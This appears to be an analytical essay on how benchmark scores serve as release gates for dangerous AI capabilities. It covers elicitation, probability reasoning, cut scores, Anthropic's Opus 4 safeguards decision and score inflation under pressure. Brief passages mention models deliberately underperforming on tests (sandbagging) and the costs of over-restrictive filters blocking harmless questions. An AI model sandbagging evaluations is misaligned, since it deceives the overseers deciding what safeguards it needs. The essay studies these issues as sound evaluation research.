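The premise about elicitation is the hardest to check, because nobody can prove that a better way of using the model doesn't exist. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cyber security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Anyone who had ruled out this skill based on the first result would have been wrong.

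Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. They are right about what evaluations can prove, but a developer deciding about misuse only needs its staff to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, as they partly acknowledge. The staff may have advantages, such as versions without safety training and the ability to train the model further. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4, including "helpful-only" ones that refuse less, and gave its decision-makers the best score any version achieved. Barnett and Thiergart still think current evaluations very likely miss important capabilities. The staff's advantage also disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, since attackers can then use the same methods and have years to improve them.

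A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, and its low score then understates its ability.

A low score can also result from a small testing budget. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 on designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources, and recommend that Anthropic publish how the score changes with a larger budget. A low score is fairly good evidence of inability if the score levels off as the budget grows, but it mostly reflects the budget if the score is still rising at the largest budget tested.

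Evaluators also have to decide how many attempts to count, which should depend on whether a user could recognise a good answer after seeing it. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but would have scored 81% if Anthropic had counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was correct. For two long virology tasks, it counted the model as successful if any of five attempts succeeded.

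### Why a high score seldom proves danger

A low benchmark score can rule out a danger if the harm requires the tested skill, but a high score establishes danger only if that skill is enough, together with what an attacker already has, to cause the harm. Similarly, failing an eyesight test can rule out a driver, but passing it doesn't show that someone can drive, because driving takes much more than good eyesight.

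Barnett and Thiergart write that success at a task conclusively establishes the capability. This holds for the task itself, but someone making a biological weapon would also need materials, laboratory skill and persistence. In the Active Site trial, models chosen for their high scores did not detectably help more novices finish the core work. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, nevertheless argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Such examples are closer to the harm than a quiz score, but they don't show how many users could follow the guidance successfully.

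A high score is the best evidence of a dangerous capability when the test is nearly the same as the harmful act. A model that breaks into a realistic, defended network has done most of what a criminal would want from it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By the time OpenAI released Astra, it had concluded that the model had those capabilities. Biologists have no comparably quick way to determine whether a model has dangerous biological capabilities, since a laboratory trial takes months.

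### Working through the probabilities

An example with invented numbers makes the difference between the two inferences easier to see. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model would score high on the test 98% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time, because many harmless models are good at biology.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. The high scorers would be 98 of the dangerous models and 540 of the harmless ones, so the probability that a high-scoring model is dangerous is

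98/(98 + 540) ≈ 15%.

The low scorers would be 2 dangerous models and 360 harmless ones, so the probability after a low score is

2/(2 + 360) ≈ 0.6%.

A low score on this test is therefore much stronger evidence than a high score. It cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 20, while a high score raises them by a factor of only 1.6.

If poor elicitation made dangerous models score low 20% of the time instead of 2%, the low scorers would include 20 dangerous models, and a model with a low score would have about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If elicitation were good but the test had become so easy that harmless models scored high 95% of the time, a high score would give the developer almost no evidence that a model is dangerous.

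| Situation | Dangerous models scoring high | Harmless models scoring high | Probability of danger after a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, good elicitation | 98% | 60% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Poor elicitation | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| Saturated test | 98% | 95% | 10% | 4% |

For a high score to mean that a model is at least 50% likely to be dangerous, no more than about 11% of harmless models could score high. For a probability of 90%, the limit would be about 1%. Few written tests are likely to be that selective, because general ability drives so much of the score. General ability also raises scores on other tests, so each added test provides less new evidence. High scores on two independent tests as good as the one in the first row would raise the probability to 23%, but two biology quizzes are far from independent and would raise it by less.

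The starting probability matters too. A developer who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the dangerous capability, perhaps because the previous model was a borderline case, would still put the chance at about 5% after a low score on the good test. The same low score is therefore less reassuring about a stronger successor than it was about a weak model.

Nobody knows the real percentages. To estimate how often dangerous models score high, researchers would need a set of models already shown to be dangerous by some other means.

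### Where to put the cut score

Developers usually base their cut scores on expert performance. Anthropic used the expert average of 22.1% for the Virology Capabilities Test and human baselines for LAB-Bench and the questions on biological weapons.

School examiners and licensing boards have methods for setting a pass mark that start from the decision about who should pass. In the method named after the psychologist William Angoff, a panel imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that person's chance of answering each question correctly. If the estimates for a five-question test are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, they add up to 3, so the pass mark is 3 out of 5, or 60%. In the contrasting-groups method, teachers use evidence other than the test to sort pupils into those who have mastered the subject and those who haven't. The examiners then choose the score that best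 separates the two groups.

A safety team could adapt Angoff's method by asking biosecurity specialists to imagine a model just capable enough to give a novice the help described in the team's framework. The specialists would have to explain what such a model could and couldn't answer, reasoning that an expert baseline skips. They might well disagree, as Murray and colleagues' experts did about what a model that could solve the hardest Cybench task would do for a criminal group. The contrasting-groups method would give better evidence, but it needs models whose effect on people is already known, the same information that was missing in the probability example.

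Outscoring virologists on a test doesn't show how much harm a model could do, because virologists' ability to do harm comes from years of growing viruses rather than from answering test questions. A virologist who gets 22% of these questions right can still grow a virus, but a model that gets 44% right cannot do it alone, and may or may not be able to help a beginner do it.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that companies were starting to set thresholds so high that real virologists, who know enough to cause significant harm, wouldn't count as concerning enough. Expert averages may therefore be too low or too high as cut scores, and developers can't tell which until someone works out how the average relates to the amount of help a novice needs. What counts as "expert level" also depends partly on how hard the question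 writers made the test. The article gives expert averages of 60% for WMDP, 79% for LAB-Bench's protocol questions and 38% for BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory protocols.

Developers sometimes use their own previous model for comparison instead. Anthropic had no clear cutoff score for the creative biology questions, so it treated a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence for ruling out danger. It acknowledged that, with this reasoning, a series of small changes can cross a threshold unnoticed. If a company tolerates a rise of 5 points each time, the fifth new model could score 25 points above the one it originally judged safe.

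### What saturation does to the inference

Models have passed these cut scores quickly. According to Transformer, they reached human level on GPQA within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the protocol questions, close to the experts' 79%. OpenAI's o3 had already passed the cut score on the Virology Capabilities Test when the test was published in April 2025. AI Frontiers reported that it had outscored 95% of the expert virologists.

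GPQA is now saturated and LAB-Bench has a harder successor, but the virology test still has room at the top.

A test stops being useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities once most harmless models pass the cut score, which happens well before scores approach the maximum. In the example above, the good test helped clear 360 of the 900 harmless models by giving them low scores, while the saturated test helped clear only 45. This may explain why Anthropic called the virology test saturated when Opus 4 was still far from a perfect score. With the expert average as the cut score, the test could no longer rule anything out. Both new models also passed a programming task, which Anthropic described in the same system card as "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation".

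A developer can raise the cut score to make low scores common again, but some dangerous models will then fall below it. If 60% of harmless models pass at the higher cut score, as before, but only 80% of dangerous models do, a low score will leave a 5% probability of danger, the same as with poor elicitation. To raise the cut score safely, the developer needs evidence that dangerous models would still reach it, and an expert average doesn't provide that.

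The other option is to stop arguing from inability. Chan told Transformer that once models can do dangerous things, the argument has to be that close supervision and safeguards prevent them from doing so. Buck Shlegeris, who studies such safeguards at Redwood Research, predicted in the same article that arguments from inability would fail within a year.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had needed. Its safety framework at the time used AI Safety Levels and required Level 3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below that threshold to need only Level 2.

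Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company made part of the decision before it had the test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It expected models to approach the threshold soon, and wanted to be ready and to practise running the protections.

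The tests of Opus 4 then gave mixed results. In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or both the internet and the model. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Evaluation | Cut score | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times the control group's score or less is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant risk | 2.53 times |
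| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Reached on three |

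Anthropic used judgment in applying these cut scores. The planning trial's result was below 2.8, which should have been acceptable, but the company considered it too close to the cut score to rule out the risk. The first virology task scored above the rule-in line, yet Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. Deloitte's specialists, who had also questioned the model over three days, saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but they saw critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

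The caution about the planning trial was reasonable, because the ratio was very imprecise. The control group averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 points, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. With the Opus 4 average held at 63%, the ratio would be 5.3 if the control group's true average were 12%, and 1.7 if it were 38%. Even if the 13 points describe the spread between participants and not the uncertainty in the average, the average of about nine people would have a standard error of around 4 points, enough to move the ratio to either side of 2.8. The trial also could not have reached the upper line, because with the control group at 25%, perfect plans from everyone who had the model would have produced a ratio of only 4.

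The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision, after a separate internal team had criticised the findings. They concluded that they had not established that Opus 4 needed Level 3 but could not rule it out. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave the same reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, where he said the specific worry was that the model could help a novice terrorist. The new protections included classifiers to block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic left open a return to Level 2 if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

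Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at Level 2. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the two long virology tasks, so neither score ruled out the risk, and it also exceeded the expert average on the virology test. Anthropic relied on the overall pattern of results, including a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial. That trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one.

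### The weapons threshold in August 2026

By the time Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to July 15, the question Opus 4 had left open no longer mattered much, because the company was already treating its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities (roughly the old Level 3 threshold). The dispute had moved to CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on May 26, 2026. According to the wording on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at whether a model can replace experts and leaves out other ways it could help.

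The evidence had also changed. In 2025, Anthropic could compare many of its results with a published number. In August 2026, according to Mowshowitz, it relied on uplift trials, comparisons with expert performance, experts' impressions and how helpful models were with realistic biological work. These are closer to the capability of interest than a multiple-choice test, but harder for outsiders to check. MCNAIR's reviewers, who assessed the later Mythos 5.1, agreed that it was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. They also found that the judgement depended heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that no outside body had verified it.

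Anthropic also seems to have handled doubt differently at the higher threshold, CB-2, than at the lower one. It treated Opus 4 as having crossed the lower threshold because it could not show otherwise. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because the public version of Mythos 5 had strict biology filters.

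The risk report rated the danger from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and much of that rating depends on quantities that no benchmark measures. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave each potential attacker a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each resulting weapon a 5–20% chance of use within a decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single attacker, a 400-fold range. Testing the model can inform only the estimate of whether an attempt would succeed. Mowshowitz considers several of the figures too low.

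### Justified precaution or a decision without evidence

One reason to act on an inconclusive high score is timing. AI Frontiers points out that safeguards can take months to build, so waiting for proof of the threat means waiting too long. A co-author of the article had advised on two of the tests it cites, but the point about timing doesn't depend on those tests. Another reason is that failing to safeguard a dangerous model does more harm than safeguarding a harmless one. If it did 100 times as much harm, safeguards would be worthwhile whenever the probability of danger was above about 1%.

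With the invented numbers from earlier, a high score raises the probability from 10% to 15%. Both figures are above that line, so the developer should act after a high score, but should already have acted before the test. Only a convincing low score, which lowers the probability to 0.6%, would change the decision. Anthropic's plan to protect its next leading model before testing it fits this reasoning well, because the company had reasons to expect danger and the tests did not remove them.

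The objection is that such a decision depends very little on the model's results. Someone who began with a probability of 0.5% would reach only 0.8% after the same high score and would leave the ordinary protections in place. The two people disagree about the starting probability and the harm each choice could do, and the test does almost nothing to settle either disagreement. A rule of acting whenever danger cannot be ruled out will also catch nearly every capable model once the tests are saturated, including harmless ones. The restrictions then block honest users' questions, and the developer has no obvious point at which to lift them. Ho and Berg's survey, which found developers' tests inconclusive about bioweapons, gives this objection some support.

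The precaution looks justified on the evidence available in May 2025, because the safeguards targeted a narrow range of information and Anthropic expected them to require only moderate extra computing. The critics are right that "we could not rule it out" depends on the tests as much as on the model. A company that relies on that finding should publish the starting assumptions and trade-offs that make it sufficient reason to act.

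A precaution also has to work to be justified. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not run on some contractors' traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed them, until April 2026. Mowshowitz estimates that the gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to a summary on the investment site Webull.

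## How using scores as release gates changes behaviour

A benchmark becomes a release gate when a developer uses its score to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The people who train and test the model then have a stake in the score, which may change how they work. Schools have long had this problem, and specialists in educational testing still disagree about whether such effects count as part of a test's validity.

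### The dispute over consequences

Messick argued that judging a test's validity includes looking at the effects of using it, even unintended ones. But he thought a bad outcome counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the test, such as omitting part of what it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation) or letting unrelated factors affect scores (construct-irrelevant variance). If the test measures accurately and the outcome is still bad, he considered the problem one of social policy.

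Suppose a model knows little biology but scores high on WMDP because it has learned to choose the longest answer, and its developer restricts it in response. Users lose out because the score reflects something other than biology knowledge, so Messick would count their loss against the score's validity. If the model does know a lot of virology and the restrictions deprive students of a good tutor, the score is accurate, and whether to accept that loss is a policy question.

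Shepard treats a test's use as central to its validity. In one of Shepard's examples, a 1972 case, a federal court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black pupils in classes for children then labelled mentally retarded. The judge accepted that a wrong placement did lasting damage, because those classes emphasised grooming and social skills over academic subjects. The same IQ test might be good enough for research on how alcohol in pregnancy affects children's thinking, but it was not valid for placing pupils in classes that did not help them. Shepard does exclude some considerations from validity, such as a test's cost.

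Opponents of this view accept that consequences matter but want to keep them separate from the meaning of a score. James Popham called consequential validity the right concern but the wrong concept. William Mehrens, whom Cizek quotes, compared testing to the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Whether a raised reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from whether the treatment that follows helps the patient.

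Cizek separates this into two questions, what the scores mean and whether people should use them for this purpose. A good answer to one can't make up for a poor answer to the other. If requiring a biology exam for graduation keeps more pupils in school, that doesn't show that the exam covers the curriculum. Even perfect coverage wouldn't show that schools should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail.

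Both camps still want evidence about effects before anyone uses a test for an important decision, so a developer who chooses the narrower definition of validity needs that evidence too. Cizek arguably asks for more, since his list includes costs and alternatives to testing. Lauress Wise co-chaired the committee that wrote the current edition of the Standards. In a 2014 briefing, *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, he explained that claims for a test's use require an analysis of its intended and unintended consequences, and higher levels of evidence when the use has important consequences for individuals or society.

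The wording still has some practical effect. Shepard argues that the public takes "valid" to mean adequate for its purpose, and calls it a "bait-and-switch" to use the word to mean anything less. Cizek worries that, without rigorous methods for justifying a use, the loudest and best-funded groups will decide which uses are legitimate. Both worries are reasonable when a company designs and runs its own release gate.

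### Two questions about a virology test

Suppose a developer plans to require stronger safeguards for any model that beats the expert average of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Cizek's first question, what the score means, has a fairly good answer here. The score measures how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments in writing, but not whether a beginner could carry out the advice.

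For the second question, Cizek suggests evidence on consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness. The developer would need to estimate how often harmless models will score above 22.1% and dangerous ones below it. Running 322 questions costs little, but a high score triggers expensive safeguards. Alternatives include running a laboratory trial or protecting every leading model without waiting for a score, as Anthropic had decided to do before it tested Claude Opus 4.

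Whether a restriction is fair depends on who loses by it and whether they had any notice or say. When only selected American organisations can get the less restricted Mythos 5.1, biologists elsewhere lose more than their American colleagues. Even with a perfect measure of virology troubleshooting, the developer would still have to work all of this out.

Cizek also holds that using a test typically doesn't change what its scores mean. This is probably the weakest part of his case, because people often change their behaviour once a score affects them, which may change what the score means.

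### Campbell's law and the Texas reading scores

Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell described in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some that other people had committed. This made the figures less accurate and the sentencing less just. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

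*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), a study for the research organisation RAND, measured the effect more systematically. Texas pupils had to pass the state's test to graduate from high school, and the results affected how the state judged teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. The study compared gains on this test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no consequences for pupils or schools.

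Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country. A gain of 0.49 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and a gain of 0.15 only to the 56th. If the NAEP gains are the true improvement in reading, more than half of the gain on the state test did not carry over to reading in general.

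Klein and colleagues suspected that schools were drilling pupils on the kinds of question the state asked, but they did not establish the cause. The two tests may also cover somewhat different skills. Pupils may try less hard on NAEP, but that should lower scores about equally in the first and last years and so leave the gain unchanged. Some of the progress was real, because in fourth-grade mathematics Texas pupils gained substantially more on NAEP than pupils nationwide, although their gains on the state test were larger.

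The findings were controversial because they appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how they seemed to contradict another RAND team's recent praise for the state's NAEP results. That team had compared states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds. Texas could do well in that comparison even if its own test exaggerated its progress.

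### From leaderboard to gate

A developer gains from every extra point on a public leaderboard, so it has good reason to look for better prompts and pay for more computing time. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and other European Commission researchers cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

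At a release gate for a dangerous capability, a high score costs the developer money. Suppose a model scores 18% on a virology test with ordinary prompting and would score 26% after another $100,000 of elicitation work. Suppose also that a score of 22% triggers safeguards that cost $5 million in engineering and lost sales. On a leaderboard, the developer would pay $100,000 for 8 more percentage points, but at the gate it would pay $5.1 million for a more accurate result. It can avoid the whole expense, without falsifying anything, by stopping at 18%.

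The developer can also choose convenient tests, or a convenient way of combining them. Suppose a dangerous model has a 90% chance of reaching human level on each of four tests, and the results are independent. A single test would miss the model 10% of the time. If the model has to reach human level on all four before the gate closes, as with the cut score Anthropic used for LAB-Bench, the gate will miss it 34% of the time, since

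1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

Real scores on related tests rise and fall together, so the true difference would be smaller. A developer could also have an honest reason to require high scores on all four tests, which is to avoid false alarms. A harmless model with a 60% chance of scoring high on each test would trigger the gate only 13% of the time, compared with 97% if one high score were enough. Outsiders who see only the rule can't tell which reason the developer had.

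Setting a lenient cut score is even simpler. Raising it from 22% to 30% would clear the model in the example for release even on its best score, and a developer could defend the change because nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to danger.

Training can change too. Unlike Texas schools, which had a reason to teach what was on the test, a developer that needs a low hazard score to release a model has a reason to remove that knowledge. If it removed what a public test like WMDP covers but left related knowledge in place, the score would fall further than the danger. This could happen without any intent to deceive, as it may have with O'Brien and colleagues' filter, which targeted WMDP's subject matter.

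### Which of these effects people have documented

Schools provide good evidence that pressure can inflate scores. The best-known case of deliberately low scores is Volkswagen's. In 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Volkswagen needed a low reading to pass the test, just as an AI developer needs a low score to pass a hazard gate.

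The evidence about AI developers is weaker. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that people can program a model to underperform on tests, known as sandbagging, but this doesn't show that any developer has done so. Similarly, Project Naptime's results with GPT-4 Turbo showed that weak elicitation can hide a skill, but not that anyone had held back on purpose. The case for expecting lenient tests rests mainly on what developers stand to gain.

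Developers' decisions have been mixed. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic read one result more leniently than its cut score implied and another more strictly, then adopted the stronger safeguards. Developers have less reason to evade a gate that only changes the terms of a release, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6 Astra, than one that forbids the release.

Using an ordinary research benchmark as a release gate may slightly discourage companies from understating their models' capabilities. A company that sells its model to biologists wants to advertise a high LAB-Bench score but would prefer a low one in its risk assessment. If it publishes both scores, anyone can ask why they differ.

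### Safety claims, attention and secrecy

Higher scores are better on some safety tests, so a release gate could require a minimum score. A developer might then pass by making the model more capable and present the result as progress on safety. The correlations reported in *Safetywashing*, which Eriksson and colleagues cite, show that this could happen, but they don't show that companies choose tests for this reason.

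Gates can also draw attention to whatever is easy to test. Klein and colleagues cite research in which Texas teachers reported spending an especially large amount of class time on test preparation, which left less time for other subjects. In AI, Eriksson and colleagues found that benchmarks focus too much on text and one-time tests, even though models increasingly handle images and sound and interact with people and other software. A safety team with a biology gate and a fixed budget will probably improve its biology tests before it writes any on evading human oversight. A gate made from existing benchmarks will have their gaps too, though gates did not create those gaps, since most of these benchmarks began as research tools.

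Secrecy is a harder problem because developers have good reasons for it. Questions about weapons may help an attacker, and published questions can end up in training data. But outsiders can't check private questions for faults, so flaws could persist for years. O'Brien and colleagues were able to find the shortcuts in WMDP because its questions are public.

Companies can also keep evidence private for commercial reasons, as Anthropic said it did when it redacted METR's assessment of its research. Those reasons may well be genuine, but the public then can't check a judgement about a threshold that affects the company's business.

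### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm occurs when a harmless model exceeds the cut score and its developer restricts it. Cook and Lineberry (2016), in *Consequences Validity Evidence*, compare educational assessments to mammograms. They treat an assessment as an intervention and ask whether its actual benefits outweigh its costs and adverse effects. A false positive on a mammogram can put a healthy woman through weeks of worry and a biopsy, but screening can still be worthwhile if it finds enough cancers early.

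When a benchmark score leads a developer to restrict an AI model, much of the burden falls on users who had no part in the test. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning harm. A filter that stops nine of those ten and 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless questions every day. That may be justified if the model could really help an attacker. But if the score overstated the model's ability, answering the nine harmful questions would not have helped an attacker, and users lose 10,000 answers a day for no benefit.

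These numbers are invented, but the large drop in blocked biology questions after Anthropic updated Fable 5's safeguards suggests that the earlier filter blocked many harmless ones.

Such losses are easy to overlook because a researcher who gives up on a question usually leaves no record of what the answer would have been worth. Some also harm safety, since people who develop vaccines or defend networks need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The developer also loses sales, so it has a legitimate reason to want fewer false alarms. Its interest in sales matches its users' interests when a model is harmless but conflicts with the public's when the model is dangerous.

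### Whether an imperfect gate is better than none

Defenders of gates can reply that a flawed test may still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that the tests are as accurate as in the earlier probability example. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 100 units of harm, restricting a harmless one does 1 unit, and the safeguards always work.

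| Policy | Dangerous models without safeguards | Harmless models restricted | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Gate with a good test | 2 | 540 | 740 |
| Gate with poor elicitation | 20 | 540 | 2,540 |
| Gate with a saturated test | 2 | 855 | 1,055 |
| Safeguards on every model | 0 | 900 | 900 |

All three gates are much better than no gate. But the gate with poor elicitation leads to nearly three times as much harm as putting safeguards on every model, and the gate with the saturated test is also slightly worse than that policy. A developer that can't test well might therefore do better to skip the gate and safeguard every model. The ranking depends on the assumed harms. If releasing a dangerous model did less than 18 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, even the gate with poor elicitation would be better than safeguards on every model.

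Another reply is that outside testers weaken the incentive to cheat. Evading a gate pays only if it saves more than the expected loss from getting caught. If evasion saves $5 million and outsiders would detect it a quarter of the time, getting caught has to cost more than $20 million to deter a company that thinks only about money. California's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, so much of the deterrence would have to come from customers, investors and the company's reputation.

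Outsiders can reach less favourable conclusions than the people they are checking. An outside evaluator exposed the teaching of test answers in Texarkana. After seeing Anthropic's internal data, METR's staff found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, although the company had judged that they had not. These examples don't show how often outsiders would detect deliberately weak elicitation, which is harder to recognise than a leaked answer. Outside testers also depend on the company for access, which could make them reluctant to offend it.

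Private questions should make it harder to train a model specifically for the test, or to remove only the knowledge that the test covers. The Texas results suggest that this protection is limited. The state wrote new questions every year, but their format and content changed so little that schools could still prepare pupils for them. NAEP is harder to prepare for because each pupil answers only a sample of a large set of questions, and the pupils' own teachers don't give the test.

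Klein and colleagues recommend "audit testing", which means periodically giving a separate test to see whether it shows the same gains. An outside body could do this for a hazard gate by keeping its own private questions on the same subject. If a developer filtered its training data and the model's score fell by 10 points on the public test but only 3 on the private one, much of the apparent improvement in safety would probably be specific to the public questions.

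## How to audit the inference from score to decision

A second, private test can show that a score is inflated. But even an accurate score may be a poor reason to release a model, so someone also has to examine the argument that connects the score to the decision. An outside reviewer could do this in six steps, which build on Kane's approach.

1. *Write down the exact claim and the decision.* The claim should name the model, the people using it, what they are trying to do and what they would otherwise rely on.
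2. *Break the argument into links.* Kane's four (scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision) are usually enough.
3. *List the evidence and the strongest rival explanation for each link.* If a model scored low, for example, the testers may have prompted it badly.
4. *Name the weakest link.*
5. *Say what result would overturn the decision.* The developer should do this before it has the result.
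6. *Set a date on which the argument expires.*

A claim that only reports a benchmark score doesn't need this kind of audit. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive claims, such as a percentage on a benchmark, from normative ones, such as that a model is safe enough to release. Under its rule, a score becomes part of a normative claim once somebody uses it to argue for a deployment decision or to say that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold.

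Developers can already write arguments in this form. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic set out its case on misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions) as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations. A critic can therefore dispute one of the eight, such as the claim that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, and see which conclusions depend on it.

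The fourth step tells the developer where to spend its money. Suppose a reviewer thinks the four links hold with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 40% and 80%, where each figure assumes that the earlier links hold. The whole argument then holds with a probability of

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 27%.

Perfecting the first link would raise this only to 29%, while a study that raised the third link to 80% would double it to 55%. The conclusion may be true even if the argument for it fails, but then the score isn't a reason to believe it.

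### A worked audit of LAB-Bench's protocol questions

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on LAB-Bench's protocol questions, according to Transformer. AI Frontiers reports that experts averaged 79%. Suppose a developer used these scores to argue that the model is weaker than the experts, that it therefore would not meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the company can release it without extra biological safeguards.

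Nobody can test the claim until the developer says what "meaningfully" means. Here, a novice is someone with at most two weeks of laboratory experience, as in the Active Site trial. Help is meaningful if it at least doubles the share of novices who complete a safe substitute for the dangerous work, compared with using the internet alone. Another reviewer might prefer a lower figure, since even a 50% increase could matter, but the developer has to commit to one.

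| Link | What the developer infers | Strongest rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 75% is the best the model can do on this test | Better prompting or tools would raise the score | Marking sound, elicitation unproven |
| Generalisation | The model is weaker than experts on questions like these | The gap is due to the selection of questions | Fails |
| Extrapolation | A model weaker than experts on these questions would not meaningfully help a novice | Novices need other kinds of help | Unsupported, and the weakest link |
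| Decision | The company can release the model without extra safeguards | Other users could do more with it than novices | Incomplete |

*Scoring.* Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but guessing affects the score. If each question had four options, a model that knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would average 75%. Batalis illustrates the problem by asking readers to name the capital of Laos, then asking again with London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane as the options.

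Guessing and leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, so neither undermines a claim that the model is too weak to help. An auditor checking a rule-out inference should look for whatever could make the model seem weaker than it is, which here is poor elicitation. On a test of 100 questions, four more correct answers would bring o1-preview level with the experts. Better prompts could plausibly produce those four, so this link holds only if the developer shows that it tried several ways of running the test and that the score had stopped rising.

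*Generalisation.* With 100 questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, more than the gap between the model and the experts. A model as good as the experts would score 75% or less about one time in five because of an unlucky selection of questions. The experts' average is uncertain too. The developer can fairly say that o1-preview performed at about expert level, but its argument requires nearly the opposite.

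Extrapolating from this score to real-world help would be doubtful even if the model had scored much lower. Batalis points out that finding errors someone has added to published protocols is not direct evidence that a model can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment. A model that is bad at the first task might still be good at the second, or at planning the work and explaining techniques. A novice may not need a model to find such errors, since the correct protocol is already published.

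Active Site's trial, the best available, doesn't show that a low score predicts safety. It was too small to rule out a doubling, and its models scored high on the protocol questions. If the models really gave little help, that would suggest they were safe for reasons unrelated to their scores.

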